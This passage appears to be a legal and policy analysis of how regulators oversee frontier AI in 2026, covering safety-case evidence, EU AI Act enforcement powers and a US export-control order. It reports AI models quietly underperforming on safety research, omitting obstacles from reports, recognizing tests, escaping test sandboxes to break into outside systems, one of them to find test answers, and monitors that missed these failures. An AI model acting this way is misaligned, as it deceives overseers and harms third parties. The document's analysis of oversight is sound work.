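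The most likely explanation is that Astra was overcautious about research that can look dubious, such as work on evading monitors, and did less without saying so instead of refusing. IT之家 reports that OpenAI found no sign that Astra was strategically hiding its abilities or obstructing safety work. When the researchers excluded every run in which the model had expressed even a brief ethical doubt, the gap shrank from 6 percentage points to 0.75. OpenAI could not establish the cause, though the gap had grown from almost nothing during one stage of training.

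Even so, the finding weakens the evidence from tests of dangerous ability. Developers usually take a poor score as a sign of safety, but a model that silently holds back would get the same score. The finding also matters for the first route in Anthropic's table, poor work throughout safety research, where Anthropic had rated its monitoring as weak. A developer that relies on a model to help check the next model's safety could get worse answers without knowing it.

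OpenAI's experiment is also a good example of evidence that does meet the condition. An honest and consistent model should do equally well on the same problem under either label, so any gap in performance is informative, and evaluators can see it without reading the model's reasoning. A regulator could ask for more comparisons of this kind, though they would not catch a model that worked out their purpose.

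### Whether an assessor could find the flaw

Developers' own checks missed important problems in 2026. After security incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment that severe. OpenAI's long-running model failed during internal use in ways the company's tests had not covered, and the company paused access. OpenAI's monitors also mostly failed to flag underperformance on safety research, which came to light because it annoyed employees.

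Outside testers sometimes get different results from the developer. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether Astra would exceed its instructions and attack third parties in simulated cybersecurity work. Astra completed one such attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. The behavior fell substantially when researchers stated the limits more explicitly. In OpenAI's own simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, however, Astra had produced about half as many serious warnings as its predecessor. Both results may be right, because the tests measured different things, but someone who read only OpenAI's results would have formed too favorable a view of Astra.

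An assessor therefore needs its own tests and access to the model, training records and staff. METR's most useful finding came from a question about training that testing the finished model could not easily have answered, and OpenAI's discovery started with employees' complaints. An assessor also needs protection from the company it assesses. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic had no legal obligation to answer its questions. A regulator with powers like HSE's could demand the records, and some bills in Congress would give a similar role to licensed private verifiers.

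Skilled inspectors may be harder to get than access to the models. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that understanding exactly what models can do gets harder as they become more capable (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). If the people who built the model find this hard, a newly hired inspector will find it harder.

### Whether failure has a consequence

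Opus 4 was already in use when Anthropic produced its pilot report, and the company had decided that the model was below the threshold at which its safety plan would require one. If METR had rejected the report's conclusion, Anthropic would have been embarrassed but could have kept selling the model.

Some companies hold back models that fail their own tests. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but scrapped the launch because the model was less reliable at explaining what it had done and at staying within the limits users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The cancellation was presumably expensive. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. By OpenAI's own account, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, this model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognizing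 tests. OpenAI may have had good reasons for treating the two models differently, but it set the standard, judged both models against it, and could have changed it at any time.

OpenAI ran its experiment on underperformance and published the findings voluntarily. If the law let such a result block a release, other companies would have a reason not to run similar tests. A duty to demonstrate compliance counters this only if the regulator decides which tests the demonstration must include and counts a missing test as a failure.

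### Proof of steps and proof of results

A developer can show that it took certain steps or that the risk is low. OpenAI has described some of its steps in detail. It requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a warning is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

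An inspector could use logs to check in an afternoon whether monitoring was on, how many warnings there were, and how long staff took to respond. But the logs would look much the same if the monitors missed every serious problem. Proof of steps therefore does well on the first condition and badly on the second. Buhl and colleagues do not consider it sufficient for a safety case, which has to show that the system is safe enough, not merely that the developer tested it with the best available techniques.

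Proof that risk is low is more relevant than proof that a developer took certain steps. For advanced models, though, proof of low risk depends on tests that a model may recognize and on written reasoning that may leave things out, so a regulator who accepted nothing else would be requiring something nobody can yet supply with confidence. Accepting only proof of steps would repeat the weakness of the state laws, under which a developer can follow an inadequate plan exactly and still comply.

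The best available compromise is to test whether safety measures work, rather than just check that the developer has adopted them. METR recommended that Anthropic test its monitors against deliberately flawed models or against real incidents that people had identified. Such tests don't directly measure how likely a serious incident is, and the monitors may miss kinds of failure that the tests did not include. But a claim about how well monitors perform can be proved false, and a regulator could raise the required performance as developers improved.

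### When nobody can show that a model is safe

The findings of 2026 have made the evidence that current models are safe look weaker, which strengthens the objection that a strict duty would amount to a ban. If the law required developers to prove that the chance of catastrophe was very low, an honest developer would have to admit that it couldn't. The ban would affect honest developers first, since a less scrupulous one could write a confident report.

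The objection holds if the duty applies in the same way to every use of a model. But a safety case has a scope, and a developer can demonstrate more about a narrow use than a broad one. It may be able to show that 50 employees can safely use a model with no internet connection and a log of every action, but not that the public can safely connect the model to their email and bank accounts. After its long-running model misbehaved, OpenAI added safeguards and restored limited access. If the duty varied by use, failing to demonstrate safety would restrict a model without necessarily ending its use. Lawmakers should still not assume that internal use is safe, because Anthropic expects a substantial part of the catastrophic risk from sabotage to come from models used inside the company, where they have the most powerful access.

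Another worry is that the duty would mostly produce paperwork, as the *Nimrod Review* found in military aviation. In a 217-page report about one model, a developer can easily hide a weak argument, even from itself. But METR used a list of assumptions that fits on two pages to expose the error about training. A regulator would probably learn more by asking every developer the same pointed questions, with the right to check the answers, than by waiting for a long report.

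Supporters of the duty reply that someone has to bear the uncertainty, and that it should be the company that chose to build the model and profits from it. This argument is convincing when the company can resolve the uncertainty. For example, only Anthropic could establish how it had trained Opus 4, and only Google could discover that a penalty had reached the wrong part of its training.

The reply is weaker if no test can distinguish a safe model from one that behaves well only under observation. Moving the burden of proof then won't produce the missing knowledge and only determines who loses, as it does under ALARP when estimates of the risk are far apart. Lawmakers could reasonably decide that a possible catastrophe justifies keeping a model out of wide use when its safety can't be established. They should say openly how much unexplained risk they will accept and for which uses, rather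 than leave a regulator to make that choice by rejecting one report after another.

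## What the EU AI Act lets the Commission require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable models to reduce severe risks, regardless of their own safety plans. It also lets the European Commission request safeguards that a developer did not choose. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, amendments passed that summer postponed much of the rest of the Act but did not affect these powers. Developers of models released before August 2, 2025, generally have until August 2027 to comply.

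### Four duties on the most capable models

The strictest rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk," meaning that their abilities could do large-scale harm in the EU, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. As reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the Act requires the developer of such a model to:

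1. evaluate it with standardized methods that reflect the state of the art, including attacks on the model to find its weaknesses
2. assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using it
3. document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
4. protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

The hypothetical developer that complied with California's SB 53 while relying on one multiple-choice biology exam would struggle to persuade the Commission that a single exam reflects the state of the art.

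### The code of practice, and the choice to stay outside it

Article 55 is short, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, supplies most of the detail. Academics and other independent experts led the drafting of its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), with comments from developers and many others. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, according to the Italian news site Punto Informatico, while Meta announced in 2025 that it would not.

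A developer that signs still writes its own safety plan, which the code calls a framework. The plan must define levels of risk, explain how the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, and outline the safeguards needed at each level. It must estimate when the developer's models will exceed the highest level of risk they have reached so far. It must also explain whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on decisions to proceed.

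The code does not require anyone to approve this plan. The developer must finalize it at least two weeks before releasing the model, and then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The office may therefore receive the plan only about a week before the release.

At least once a year, the developer must assess whether it has followed its plan and whether the plan is adequate. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the plan has become inadequate, such as a serious incident or near miss involving "similar models" that casts doubt on the safety of its own model. An accident at one company can therefore require its competitors to reexamine their plans. None of the three state laws has such a rule.

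Article 55 lets developers rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until official European standards replace it. According to the code, however, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A developer that follows neither the code nor a European standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. If it offers no such demonstration, it has broken the Act, even if nobody can show that its model is dangerous. But to fine a developer for inadequate safeguards, the Commission must itself find that the developer broke the rules.

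### If the code itself is inadequate

Article 56 gives the Commission a fallback similar to the Australian eSafety Commissioner's power to replace industry codes. If developers and experts had failed to finish a code by August 2025, or if the AI Office judged the finished code inadequate, the Commission could set common rules for carrying out the duties in Article 55 through an implementing act, a binding regulation that fills in the details of a law. RTR, the Austrian communications regulator, lists this among the Commission's powers under the Act.

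The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed the code as adequate in August 2025, so the fallback is not in use. The Act requires them to keep monitoring whether the code achieves its aims, and they could probably reverse that assessment. Common rules would bind every developer, including those that never signed the code. But they would be a slow remedy for one developer's weak plan, since the code could be adequate even if a company that signed it applied it badly.

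### From a question to a fine

To deal with a single developer, the Commission has a series of powers that become steadily more intrusive.

| Power | When the Commission may use it | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Information request, Article 91 | To assess whether the developer complies | Documents and answers by a deadline |
| Evaluation, Article 92 | If that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Access to the model, including its source code |
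| Request to comply, Article 93 | If the developer falls short of Article 53 or 54 | Appropriate measures to comply |
| Request to mitigate, Article 93 | If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk in the EU | Safeguards against that risk |
| Request about sales, Article 93 | Where "necessary and appropriate" | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
| Binding commitments, Article 93 | If the developer offers them in talks | Safeguards that the developer proposed |
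| Fine, Article 101 | If the developer breaks the rules intentionally or negligently | Up to 3% of yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

According to Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues." If those fail, it can send a formal information request. Under Article 91 of the Act, the request can cover the documents that a developer must keep under Article 55 and anything else the Commission needs to judge compliance.

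Evaluations could do more than anything else in the Act to reduce the regulator's dependence on the developer's account. *Article 92* requires the AI Office to consult the AI Board before an evaluation and lets the Commission appoint outside experts to carry it out. The detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect in August 2026. Evaluators may get access to the model's weights, the computers that host it and everything the developer's employees can see. They may also inspect and alter the model's state while they use it. If necessary, the Commission can make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did, which should make it harder for the developer to tune its model to their questions.

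When choosing an outside expert, the Commission must consider any contract the expert has had with a developer in the previous 12 months. This matters because few people can do the work, and many of them have worked for developers. METR, for example, would have to explain its reviews for Anthropic. The AI Office has few specialists of its own. Shortly before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

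### The missing Article 55

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, in the version current on July 27, 2026, the Commission may request measures "to comply with the obligations set out in Articles 53 and 54." This list leaves out Article 55, which contains all four safety duties. Article 53 mostly covers paperwork: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires developers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

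The Commission can request a safeguard against a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding serious and substantiated concern. A letter describing poor safety tests is therefore not enough for it to request better ones, although it can tell a developer to fix its copyright policy after reading the policy.

The omission of Article 55 may be a drafting mistake. Article 91 and the fallback in Article 56 both refer to Articles 53 and 55, and it is hard to see why lawmakers would care more about a missing representative than a missing safeguard. But there is a better argument for reading the text as it stands. Article 55 already requires developers to mitigate systemic risks. If the Commission could request any measure needed to comply with Article 55, it would never need the separate power to request mitigation, and the condition attached to that power would be pointless. Lawmakers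 may well have wanted officials to examine a model before telling its developer how to make it safer. The EU's courts are also unlikely to add a missing article to a power backed by fines, since the Court of Justice held in *Könecke* (1984) that a penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis.

This gap matters more for some failures than others. If a model gives dangerous help with pathogens, evaluators can show it and the Commission can request a safeguard, so the gap delays the Commission but does not stop it. The gap is wider for failures in how a developer works, because testing a model will not reveal, for example, that its developer reported an incident two months late. And if a safety plan is weak but the developer's current models are fairly harmless, an evaluation may raise no serious concern, so the Commission would have to wait for a more dangerous model before it could request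 a better safeguard.

The Commission can get around this gap in two ways. It can fine a developer for breaking Article 55 without requesting anything first, though the developer then has to work out the remedy. It can also accept a developer's offer to adopt particular safeguards and make that offer binding. Article 93 does not require an evaluation first, so a developer worried about a fine may agree to something the Commission could not yet have requested, and the developer drafts the text of the offer.

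The omission also makes a severe measure easier to request than a mild one, at least on a literal reading. Article 93 requires only that withdrawing a model from the market be "necessary and appropriate," so the Commission needs an evaluation to request a better filter but not to request that the developer stop selling the model. In practice, the proportionality test would usually prevent this. A court would ask why a better filter would not have been enough, and it would be a weak answer that the Commission had not yet done the evaluation needed to request one.

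### A request with a fine behind it

The European Commission's *Article 101* lists failure to comply with a measure requested under Article 93 among the grounds for a fine, so a developer can be penalized for refusing even though the Act consistently uses the word "request." Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, confirms that lawmakers intended this. For a developer with $2 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $60 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of California's SB 53.

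A request is therefore an order in most respects, but it is weaker than a specification decision under Article 8 of the Digital Markets Act, where Apple would face a further penalty for each day it disobeyed. Article 101 of the AI Act refers to "periodic penalty payments" when it explains how to set the amount, but the only sanction it authorizes is a fine. A developer that found a safeguard very expensive might calculate that a single fine would cost less, though if it kept refusing, it would risk another fine and eventually the withdrawal of its model.

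The Commission must also give the developer its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to reply before it can impose a fine. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. It is less clear whether a developer can challenge the request itself. Under the preamble, all the Commission's "decisions" are subject to court review, but Article 93 uses that word only for binding commitments. The developer would still have a good argument that it can challenge a request, because the Court held in *IBM v Commission* (1981) that companies can challenge any act with binding legal effects, whatever its form. If a court disagreed, the developer could test a doubtful request only by refusing it and risking the fine.

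If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one on first inspection.

The legal basis for interim measures is less secure than the wording suggests. The Commission wrote the implementing regulation under two clauses of the Act, one on how to carry out evaluations and the other on procedures for fines. A developer could argue that neither clause covers a power to stop sales, and that only Parliament and the Council could create one. Article 101 also doesn't list disobeying an interim measure as a ground for a fine. The Commission could reduce both problems by also requesting the restriction under Article 93.

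### How specific a measure may be

Article 93 does not limit how precisely the Commission may describe a measure. It also lacks the procedure that the Digital Markets Act sets for specification decisions, which includes a six-month deadline and consultation of third parties. The main limits on the Commission are the requirement that measures be "necessary and appropriate" and the EU's general proportionality test.

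A request has to be reasonably specific to be enforceable. If the Commission asked a developer to "improve containment," the developer could make a small change and argue that it had complied, and a court would be reluctant to uphold a fine. But the Commission describes the Act as setting the required results and leaving technical solutions to standards and codes, so a request to install a named company's software would fit poorly with that approach.

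The best requirement would probably state a measurable result and one acceptable way to achieve it. For example, the Commission could ask that no program running in a test environment be able to reach an outside computer, propose a particular network design, and accept any other design that an independent tester fails to defeat. The code supports this approach because it encourages recognizing alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. The developer could use its superior knowledge to find a cheaper design, but would have to prove that it worked.

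The implementing regulation lets the Commission reopen a closed case if the measures prove ineffective, if the developer has broken its commitments or given misleading information, or if the risk changes significantly.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

The first serious test of these powers began with an incident on July 9, 2026, before the Commission had them. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws. An agent escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test, according to the German technology site Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agent.

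Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude models had entered other organizations' systems. The models should have been in closed environments, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. The models got in through weak passwords and unprotected entry points, and did not discover any new flaws.

Commission officials confirmed to reporters at the end of July that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before announcing them (The Indian Express). The EU did better here than California, where the Hugging Face breach did not meet the definition of a reportable incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the breach under the Act but that future incidents may not be reportable.

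The AI Office judged the documents that the companies had volunteered to be insufficient, Euronews reported. It had sent its first formal information requests on August 29 to unnamed developers of some of the most advanced models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Those requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. In October, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the break-ins, asking whether the agents had affected any organizations in the EU, according to Bloomberg. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission also wants to know whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

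On October 9, the EU's scientific panel of independent experts, which advises the AI Office, held a special meeting on models that had escaped their developers' control (European Commission). The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a systemic risk, and such an alert is one of the grounds for an evaluation.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. As of December 6, it had not done so. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent information requests and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had not announced any evaluation of either company's models or any request for a safeguard. The Act sets no deadline for moving from one step to the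 next.

Under the implementing regulation, formal proceedings are the way to impose a fine, but they would not in themselves make either developer safer. To get better test environments, the Commission would still have to evaluate a model and request mitigation, or get the companies to commit to changes. Commitments seem more likely, because both developers have signed the code and have good reason to show that they have fixed the problem.

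### Whether the Act covers a test

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applied to these tests. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for such work. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so on the most natural reading the exemption covers what its developer was doing.

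A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico offered a different interpretation. The Commission will not enforce the rules during testing, but the Act starts to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. It would be absurd if a developer could break into European companies and reply that it was only doing research. But this interpretation works badly for a safety duty, because a developer has to secure its test environment before the model tries to leave. If the Act applies only once the model is out, it applies too late to require that security.

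The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose to gather data. A model's attack on a real company takes place in the real world, but it does not appear to fit this definition, because neither developer intended its agents to attack anyone.

The Commission has two stronger arguments. First, the exemption covers only work done before a model reaches the market. If any of the Claude models involved was already on sale, Anthropic cannot rely on the exemption for that model, whatever the purpose of the test. Second, Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. Once a developer releases a model in the EU, the Commission can plausibly ask whether it assessed the risks of building and testing it. People familiar with the planned proceedings told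 Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

This second argument would still not cover a model that the developer never releases. Internal use can count as placing a model on the market, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The exception for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk. But the Act generally covers systems put into use in the EU, and a model used only by its developer's staff in California may never meet that condition. The Act is therefore weakest for unreleased models, which are often a developer's most capable. Lawmakers could fix this more reliably than a court by stating that the exemption ends where a test could endanger outsiders.

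### Acting before the science is settled

Even if the Act applies, the Commission will rarely know how likely another break-in is. The leading EU judgment on that problem is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), from the Court of First Instance (now the General Court). In 1998 the Council banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people, making related medicines useless. Pfizer, the world's only producer of the drug, pointed out that nobody had proved such a transfer was harming people, and that an EU scientific committee had advised that there was no immediate risk.

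The Court upheld the ban. Public authorities may act before a risk's reality and seriousness become fully apparent, because waiting for proof could mean waiting for the harm. The Court attached conditions, though:

- The authority cannot rely on a purely hypothetical risk. The scientific data available at the time must adequately support its concern.
- It must get as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, from independent experts.
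- It may depart from its experts' advice, but it must explain why, with reasons of at least comparable scientific weight.
- It decides how much risk society should accept, but it cannot demand that there be none.

The "serious and substantiated concern" standard in Article 93 fits this approach well. The Commission needs more than a plausible story about what a model might do, but it does not have to show that a catastrophe is probable. The ban on zero-risk demands also partly addresses the worry that requiring developers to demonstrate safety would amount to banning new models, since a developer could challenge a request to prove that its agents can never escape.

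Pfizer's drug had been in use for decades, and scientists understood fairly well how resistance spreads. Evaluators of a frontier model have much less evidence, particularly when the model may recognize that it is being tested. Courts would also defer less to a request to one developer than to the Council's general ban, so a thorough evaluation matters even more.

### A hypothetical: three measures after a break-in

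This example is invented. A developer sells a model in the EU and keeps testing it in California. In one test, the model escapes and breaks into a Belgian hospital's computers. The Commission evaluates the model, and its experts find that the model often looks for ways to escape when a task is too hard, and that only the developer's staff check the test environments. The Commission has serious and substantiated concern that this could lead to large-scale attacks. The research exemption does not apply because the model is already on the market.

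The developer sets up 2,000 closed test environments a year. One in 100 has a gap that leads to the internet, and the model uses one in ten of these gaps to break into something, for a total of two break-ins a year. The developer also runs 100 tests a year in which the model is supposed to use live websites. One in 100 of these ends in a break-in, which adds one more a year.

The Commission considers having outside specialists attack each closed environment before use, banning live internet access in tests, and withdrawing the model from the EU market. The specialists would find nine in ten of the gaps in these environments. Instead of banning live access, the developer proposes the milder step of limiting tests on live websites to an approved list of sites whose owners have agreed. This would prevent nine in ten of the break-ins from those tests.

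| Measure | Break-ins a year from closed tests | Break-ins a year from live-website tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new measure | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Outside checks | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Ban on live internet | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Outside checks and approved list | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Outside checks and ban | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Withdrawal from the EU market | 2 | 1 | 3 |

**Outside checks** pass the proportionality test easily. They are suitable because they find gaps that the developer's staff miss. Having the developer's own employees check twice would be a valid alternative only if it worked as well, and people who overlooked a gap once may overlook it again. The cost is modest compared with the harm of a break-in at a hospital. To limit the burden, the Commission should let the developer choose its testers, as long as they are qualified and independent of it. The European Commission's *Requirements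 for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarizes a workshop the AI Office held on what such independence requires.

**A ban on live internet** is a harder case. It would do nothing about the closed tests, which were never supposed to have internet access and were where Anthropic's real incidents happened. The ban would stop the break-ins from live-website tests, and the approved list would stop nearly all of them. Whether the list is an adequate alternative depends on how the Commission defines its aim. If the aim is no break-ins at all, only the ban achieves it, but under *Pfizer* the Commission cannot demand zero risk. If the aim is to make break-ins rare, the list is probably enough and the ban is unnecessary.

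With outside checks in place, the ban would prevent one more break-in every ten years than the list would. But the developer could no longer test on live websites, which may be the best way to discover how an agent behaves before millions of people use it. A permanent ban could therefore make the public less safe, and a court should find it excessive unless a single break-in could be catastrophic. A ban lasting a few weeks, until the specialists have finished their first round of checks, would be much easier to justify. The ban in *Pfizer* also had a date by which the Commission had to review it.

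**Withdrawal** fails at the first step, because the break-ins happen in the developer's tests, and the tests would continue in California. The threat of losing the EU market might put pressure on the developer, but the Act provides fines for that purpose. The answer would be different if evaluators found that the model also broke into systems while working for customers. If customers gave it 10 million tasks a year and one in a million ended in a break-in, there would be ten break-ins a year, far more than the tests cause. Even then, the Commission should first consider a restriction, such as letting customers use the model as a chatbot but not as an agent with internet access.

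The developer will dispute the numbers, especially the one-in-ten chance that the model uses a gap. Suppose its own engineers put that chance at 1 in 100 and the Commission's experts put it at 1 in 2. The closed tests would cause from 0.2 to 10 break-ins a year. Under *Pfizer*, the Commission may act on its experts' figure if they have real test results to support it, without waiting for a break-in at another hospital. The disagreement hardly matters for the outside checks, which are cheap enough to be worthwhile even at the lower figure if a break-in could shut down a hospital. The choice of figure would matter a great deal for a measure that cost the developer most of its European revenue.

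All of this assumes that the Commission has finished its evaluation. A week after the break-in, it would have only a news report and the developer's apology. It could not yet request outside checks, even though they best fit the risk. It could request withdrawal, but that would probably be disproportionate. It could also order interim measures if it could point to an apparent breach and urgent danger. Otherwise it would have to ask the developer to offer the checks voluntarily.

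## The June 2026 US order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market one day after senior officials heard of a weakness in one of them. The department had no AI safety law to use, so it used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. The order did not tell Anthropic what it had to do. Anthropic added a safeguard, made several promises and had both models back on the market within three weeks. The European Commission, by contrast, has to evaluate a model before it can request a safeguard. Australia's eSafety Commissioner told companies what they had to do when she replaced two weak industry codes, but she took far longer than the Commerce Department.

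### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are versions of the same model, which is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted organizations for defending computer systems.

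Anthropic and the US government already distrusted each other. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. Officials were also alarmed that a South Korean telecommunications company, which they suspected of having ties to China, had received access to Mythos. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

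On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way around a Fable 5 safeguard. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which gives this sequence for June 12:

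1. Officials spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, by an official's account.
2. At 1 p.m. the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, by the account of a source at the company.
3. Shortly after 5 p.m. Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls on both models.
4. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

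### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the department's export-control bureau privately tells one company that it needs a license. These letters take effect immediately, without public comment. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is the power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

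The letter required a license before any "foreign person" could have access, even inside the United States. Export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export." A German engineer working at Anthropic's San Francisco office on a temporary visa would therefore need a license.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Many people also reach a model through another company's software, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out, so Anthropic might never deal with them directly. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for any violation, so the only safe way to exclude foreigners that evening was to suspend access for all users.

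It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The export-control bureau advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that users receive the model's answers but not its weights or source code. The department could reply that foreign developers can train their own models on those answers. But the regulations exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software from the deemed-export rule, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

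The law professor Alan Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he argues that some of the models' answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed for cyberattack tools. He finds the legal authority plausible but thinks a ban on all foreign access would depend on whether Anthropic's filters worked. In his view, the export rules fit the model weights best, but Anthropic's customers never receive them, so controlling the weights would mainly affect foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

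### What changed before the models came back

Anthropic trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in more than 99 percent of cases, the new classifier stops the method Amazon found. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to tell what standard they had failed.

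In his June 30 letter, Lutnick also relied on three commitments from Anthropic, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The company agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to models that advance national security capabilities and to provide computing power for government research.

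According to iTnews, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments." Anthropic could therefore lose its most valuable products again, even through no fault of its own, whereas a developer that breaks binding commitments under the EU AI Act risks a fine.

The public record suggests that Anthropic designed the classifier and negotiated with officials over whether it was enough. The June 12 letter did not specify a safeguard. Officials reportedly insisted at first on protections that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. They later accepted a classifier that fails in up to 1 percent of attempts with one known method. According to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic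 to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. By that account, officials judged a company's proposal, as the offshore regulator does with a safety case, but without a published standard for accepting it.

This kind of pressure works because a withdrawn model earns nothing, which gives the developer a strong reason to use its knowledge to find a fix quickly. But a developer that doesn't know what will satisfy officials also has a reason to offer stricter safeguards than necessary. As an invented example, suppose Fable 5 receives 10 million programming requests a day and 100 of them use the reported method. The new classifier would stop 99 of those. If it also blocked one more harmless request in every thousand, it would interrupt about 10,000 legitimate tasks a day, roughly 100 for each misuse it stopped.

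The benefit may also be small. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and Anthropic found in tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had identified, according to Amazon's report. If that is right, the classifier mostly changed which model would answer.

### Whether the order was proportionate

American courts would not apply the EU's proportionality test to this order, but the test helps separate its defensible parts from the rest.

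Lutnick's stated aim was to keep the models from military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave this concern some factual basis. But White House adviser David Sacks publicly described the order mainly as a way to make Anthropic fix Fable 5.

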